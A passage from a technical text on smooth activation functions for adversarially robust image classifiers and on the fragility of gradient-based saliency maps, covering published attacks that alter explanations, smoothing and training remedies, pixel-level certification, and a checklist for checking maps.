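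Whether SiLU beats ReLU on CIFAR-10 depends on the training recipe. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU gained 0.8 points over ReLU without additional images and 1.13 points with them, but the ranking of the other smooth activations changed between the two settings. Huang and colleagues found that ReLU usually performed best after 100 epochs of adversarial training, even when weight decay was tuned for each activation. SiLU performed best with 400 epochs and weight averaging.

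The ImageNet results are harder to reconcile with the recommended max|σ″| range of 4 to 10. SiLU, at 0.5, gave the best result, while softplus did worse even though its value of 2.5 is closer to the range. The two studies used different images, attacks and training methods, so their learned scales may also have differed. The same max|σ″| could then correspond to a wide bend in one network and a narrow one in the other.

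That could remove the conflict, but these results don't show that it does. A direct test would sweep α on ImageNet and record the spread of the pre-activations after training. Without that test, a range of 4 to 10 is a reasonable starting point for CIFAR-sized images rather than a general rule.

### How to choose

The right activation depends on what one wants from the network.

For a proof about random networks, the activation must first satisfy the theorem's conditions. Daniely and Mehalel's convolutional theorem allows SiLU, GELU and shifted softplus, but not tanh or ReLU. Because the weight distribution is fixed, a permitted activation with a smaller max|σ″| gives a tighter bound on the gradient change. The activation also affects the lower bound on the gradient's length, so one should compare the two bounds. If the network must use ReLU, the proof has to instead count the neurons that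 change sign.

For a curvature certificate, the steps are:

1. Train with a smooth activation from the start, because the certificate does not cover ReLU networks.
2. Prefer an activation whose slope never exceeds 1, such as softplus or tanh. GELU's slope reaches 1.13, so over eight layers it can multiply the Lipschitz bound by up to 2.7.
3. Limit the layers' spectral norms or penalise the bound on the network's curvature during training. Lowering α alone is not enough, because larger weights can undo it.
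4. Compare the certified radii on validation images, since max|σ″| doesn't include the effect of the weights or the margin.

If a Lipschitz certificate is sufficient, the activation doesn't need a finite max|σ″| at all.

For robust accuracy after training, the aim is to find the activation and settings that work best together:

1. Train a ReLU network as the baseline. If the training method penalises the input gradient, use GELU instead, since that penalty worked poorly with ReLU.
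2. Add softplus with α between 16 and 40, or Swish with α between 8 and 20. Both ranges correspond to a max|σ″| between 4 and 10. For ImageNet, include SiLU as well.
3. Exempt the scales and shifts of batch normalisation from weight decay, and tune the weight decay separately for each activation.
4. If robust accuracy is much higher on training images than on validation images, stop earlier or lower α. If it is low on both, raise α. With a large amount of additional data, let training choose α.
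5. Repeat the best settings with several random seeds, choose between them on validation images, and run AutoAttack on the test images only at the end.

The third form in Yu and colleagues' family is rarely worth the extra time and memory. In their timing test, 20 epochs of ordinary training took 8.9 minutes and 2.3 GB of memory with the third form, compared with 6.3 minutes and 1.0 GB with the first form and 5.9 minutes and 0.7 GB with ReLU.

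## Checking explanations that are read off the gradient

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered for a prediction. The simplest kind displays the input gradient of the predicted class's score, so a pixel is bright if its entry in the gradient is large. Because the map depends on the score's derivative rather than the value used to make the prediction, a small change to the input can rearrange the map without changing the prediction.

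### A turn through a right angle

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

For positive x₁, it returns the larger of its inputs. At (1.01, 1), the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map attributes the score entirely to the first input. At (1, 1.01), the score is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map attributes it entirely to the second. The gradient turns by 90° between these two points, which are only 0.014 apart.

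*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses a sketch of a similar turn in the gradient to explain why the saliency maps of real networks are fragile.

### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes to an image that alter its map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They took 300 small steps. Each step either reduced the importance of the top pixels or moved the map's centre of mass. The derivative of a ReLU network's map is zero almost everywhere, so they computed the steps with softplus in place of ReLU and tested the resulting images on the original network.

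They compared three kinds of map: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (such as a black image) to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. DeepLIFT passes shares of the score back through the layers, according to how much each neuron's activity differs from its activity at a baseline.

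They measured the change by the rank correlation between the two maps and by the overlap between their 1,000 most important pixels. They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet images on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left an average overlap of less than 30% for all three methods, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

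The attacks were far more effective than random changes of the same size. The attacks never changed the predicted class and hardly affected the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one photograph of a truck, a targeted attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above it.

Averaging along a line doesn't always help, though. In the two-input network with a baseline of zero, every point on the line from the baseline to (1.01, 1) has the gradient (1, 0). Integrated gradients therefore gives (1.01, 0) at that point and (0, 1.01) at the other. The same problem can arise in any ReLU network without offsets, because multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change the gradient.

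Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Let h(x) be the map, F(x) the network's outputs and t the target map. They used gradient descent to find an image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + c·‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²,

where c sets the balance between matching the target and preserving the outputs. They tested six explanation methods on the convolutional network VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet images for each. The new maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They could give a picture of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out a sentence. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

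### What limits the change

Rearranging a saliency map takes at least two neurons with different weight vectors. The gradient of a single neuron σ(w·x) is σ′(w·x)·w, which always lies along w, so moving the input multiplies every entry by the same factor. Normalising the map as Ghorbani and colleagues do removes this factor and leaves the map unchanged, although they call a single neuron the simplest model that an attacker can exploit. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) applies the curvature bound for a single neuron to saliency maps, but that bound limits only how bright the map is, not which pixels stand out.

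For deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the gradient's Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers, of ‖W‖² times the Lipschitz constant of σ′. They call the argument suggestive, but it is wrong as stated, because the Lipschitz constant of a product of functions can exceed the product of their constants. For example, if one layer is linear, its σ′ is constant and the formula gives zero for the whole network, even if the other layers make the gradient vary sharply. The layer-by-layer bound avoids this by adding a term for each layer. That bound also grows with the spectral norms of the weights, so the advice of Ghorbani and colleagues to limit these norms is still sound.

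Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through geometry. An attacker who keeps the score fixed moves along a level surface, the set of inputs with that score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction turns only as fast as the surface bends. If the surface's curvature is at most λ in every direction, then

change in the unit gradient ≤ λ × distance along the surface.

The curvature λ is at most the Hessian's norm divided by the gradient's length, the ratio that low-curvature networks limit. For softplus of sharpness α, the paper proves that λ is at most αC, where C depends on the weights and on a lower bound for the gradient's length. As before, ReLU has no finite bound.

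### Smoothing the explanation

This suggests a remedy, which is to keep the ReLU network for predictions but replace ReLU with softplus when computing the map. It needs no retraining. The table shows the result for the two-input network.

| Activation for the map | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (1, 1.01) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| Softplus, α = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 50° |
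| Softplus, α = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 5.7° |
| Softplus, α = 1 | (0.236, 0.498) | (0.229, 0.502) | 0.9° |

At α = 10, the level curve's maximum curvature is about 7.1, so its turn over a distance of 0.014 is bounded by about 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. The actual turn is almost exactly equal to this bound.

The map for α = 1 is the most stable but misleading. It shows the second input as about twice as important as the first, although the two are almost equally important in the original network. The softplus bend is so wide here that it also reduces the slope of the first neuron, which is fully active in the ReLU network.

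One can test this on the original network by moving each input 0.5 up and 0.5 down from (1.01, 1). The score varies by 0.51 when the first input moves and by 0.49 when the second does. The map for α = 10 matches these numbers much better than the maps for ReLU and α = 1.

On VGG-16, lowering α brought the maps of manipulated images closer to the original maps, and values around 1 worked well. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful. However, at small α the gradient map no longer matched the ReLU network's gradient and instead resembled the maps of other explanation methods.

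SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. For a single ReLU neuron, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over a suitable noise distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks the two methods give similar-looking maps, but SmoothGrad needs a forward and a backward pass for each copy, while softplus needs one of each in total.

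SmoothGrad's faithfulness depends on how it averages the gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the original score averaged over the noise. Some versions average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each input, SmoothGrad's exact average at (1.01, 1) is (0.53, 0.47). But averaging 50 noisy copies estimates each entry only to within about 0.07, so two runs on the same input can differ by more than the exact averages at the two points do.

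### Training the network instead

In the later paper *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues change the network itself. They train with weight decay, softplus activations and a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of the score's input Hessian. They estimate this sum from random directions, because calculating it exactly takes a backward pass for every input value. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) includes an exact Hessian penalty in its comparison, but only on three tabular datasets. Another method in that comparison penalises only the largest eigenvalue.

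The table shows the correlation between the maps of CIFAR-10 test images before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the score back through the layers.

| Explanation | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
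|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These figures are for random noise, so an attacker could probably still do considerably more damage. Moderate weight decay and softplus with α of 5 or 10 reduced accuracy slightly or not at all, but stronger settings and a large Hessian penalty reduced it more. The gradient map is faithful in the sense that it is the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions, but it can't explain the decisions of the network that this one replaced.

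Bhusal and colleagues tested adversarial training, with and without a block that blurs the outputs of an early layer. The table shows their results for gradient maps. Sparsity is higher when the map concentrates on fewer pixels. Output instability measures the change in the map relative to the change in the class scores. The deletion score measures how much removing the highlighted pixels harms the prediction, so a higher value suggests a more faithful map.

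| Data | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | adversarial, blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

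Adversarial training made the maps more stable under random noise, and blurring helped further. Output instability rose with adversarial training, but this ratio also rises when the class scores change less, which is the aim of adversarial training. The increase therefore doesn't show that the maps themselves became less stable, though Bhusal and colleagues see it as a drawback of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, blurring barely reduced output instability.

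In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the blurred networks easiest to understand, while 15% chose the maps from ordinarily trained networks. These preferences show which maps look convincing but don't establish whether the maps are faithful to the networks.

### Certifying individual pixels

Randomised smoothing, which can certify a prediction, can also certify parts of a map. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) computes maps for 100 noisy copies of an image and marks the top K% of pixels in each map. If a pixel reliably falls on the same side of the cut-off in more than 75% of noisy copies, its label in the smoothed map can't change unless the image moves by at least a certain distance. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, that distance is 0.10.

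In a comparison of twelve explanation methods on ImageNet, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost no pixels that passed. The best methods were LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. The failures don't prove that gradient maps change within a distance of 0.10, because the noise moves the image hundreds of times as far.

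A certified map can still be uninformative. When Anani, Lorenz and colleagues computed gradient maps at ResNet-18's last spatial layer instead of at the input, a large share of the pixels passed certification. But the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four images side by side, the maps were no better than chance at locating the correct one.

### Accurate maps of an unstable network

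Ghorbani and colleagues raise an objection to calling these maps wrong. A gradient map is supposed to show how the score responds to very small changes to an input, and it does so correctly before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network responds differently at the two inputs. On this view, smoothing the map hides a real weakness of the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the network.

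The objection is correct about what a gradient is, but people usually want to learn more than that from a map. At (1.01, 1), the map (1, 0) holds only until the difference between the inputs changes by 0.01. Someone asking which input mattered is probably thinking of larger changes, and for those the two inputs matter about equally.

Part of the gradient may also be unrelated to the network's outputs on real data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proves that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, one can freely choose the derivatives perpendicular to the surface without changing any output on it. For example, if x₂ is zero in all real inputs, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ give identical scores on the data, but x₂ has almost all the weight in the second function's gradient map.

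The right map therefore depends on the question. One needs the raw gradient to find out how an attacker could exploit the network, because a smoothed map could hide the danger. A smoothed map can be better for explaining a prediction in terms of larger changes, as long as one states the distance over which it averages. One can also show where the explanation is unstable by adding a VarGrad map, which shows how much each gradient entry varies across noisy copies of the input.

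Another option is to show how an image would have to change for the network to favour a different class, which avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) do this in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. The network must be very robust, because for ordinary networks the change looks like faint noise. Their robust CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of only 68.4% on unmodified images.

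Before relying on a gradient map, one should:

1. Recompute it for noisy copies with the same predicted class, and measure the rank correlation and the overlap of the top pixels.
2. Attack the map directly if someone might have manipulated the input, since random noise usually misses the worst change.
3. For a softplus map, check that the softplus network's scores are close to the original network's.
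4. Change the highlighted features by a realistic amount and see whether the original network's score responds as the map predicts.
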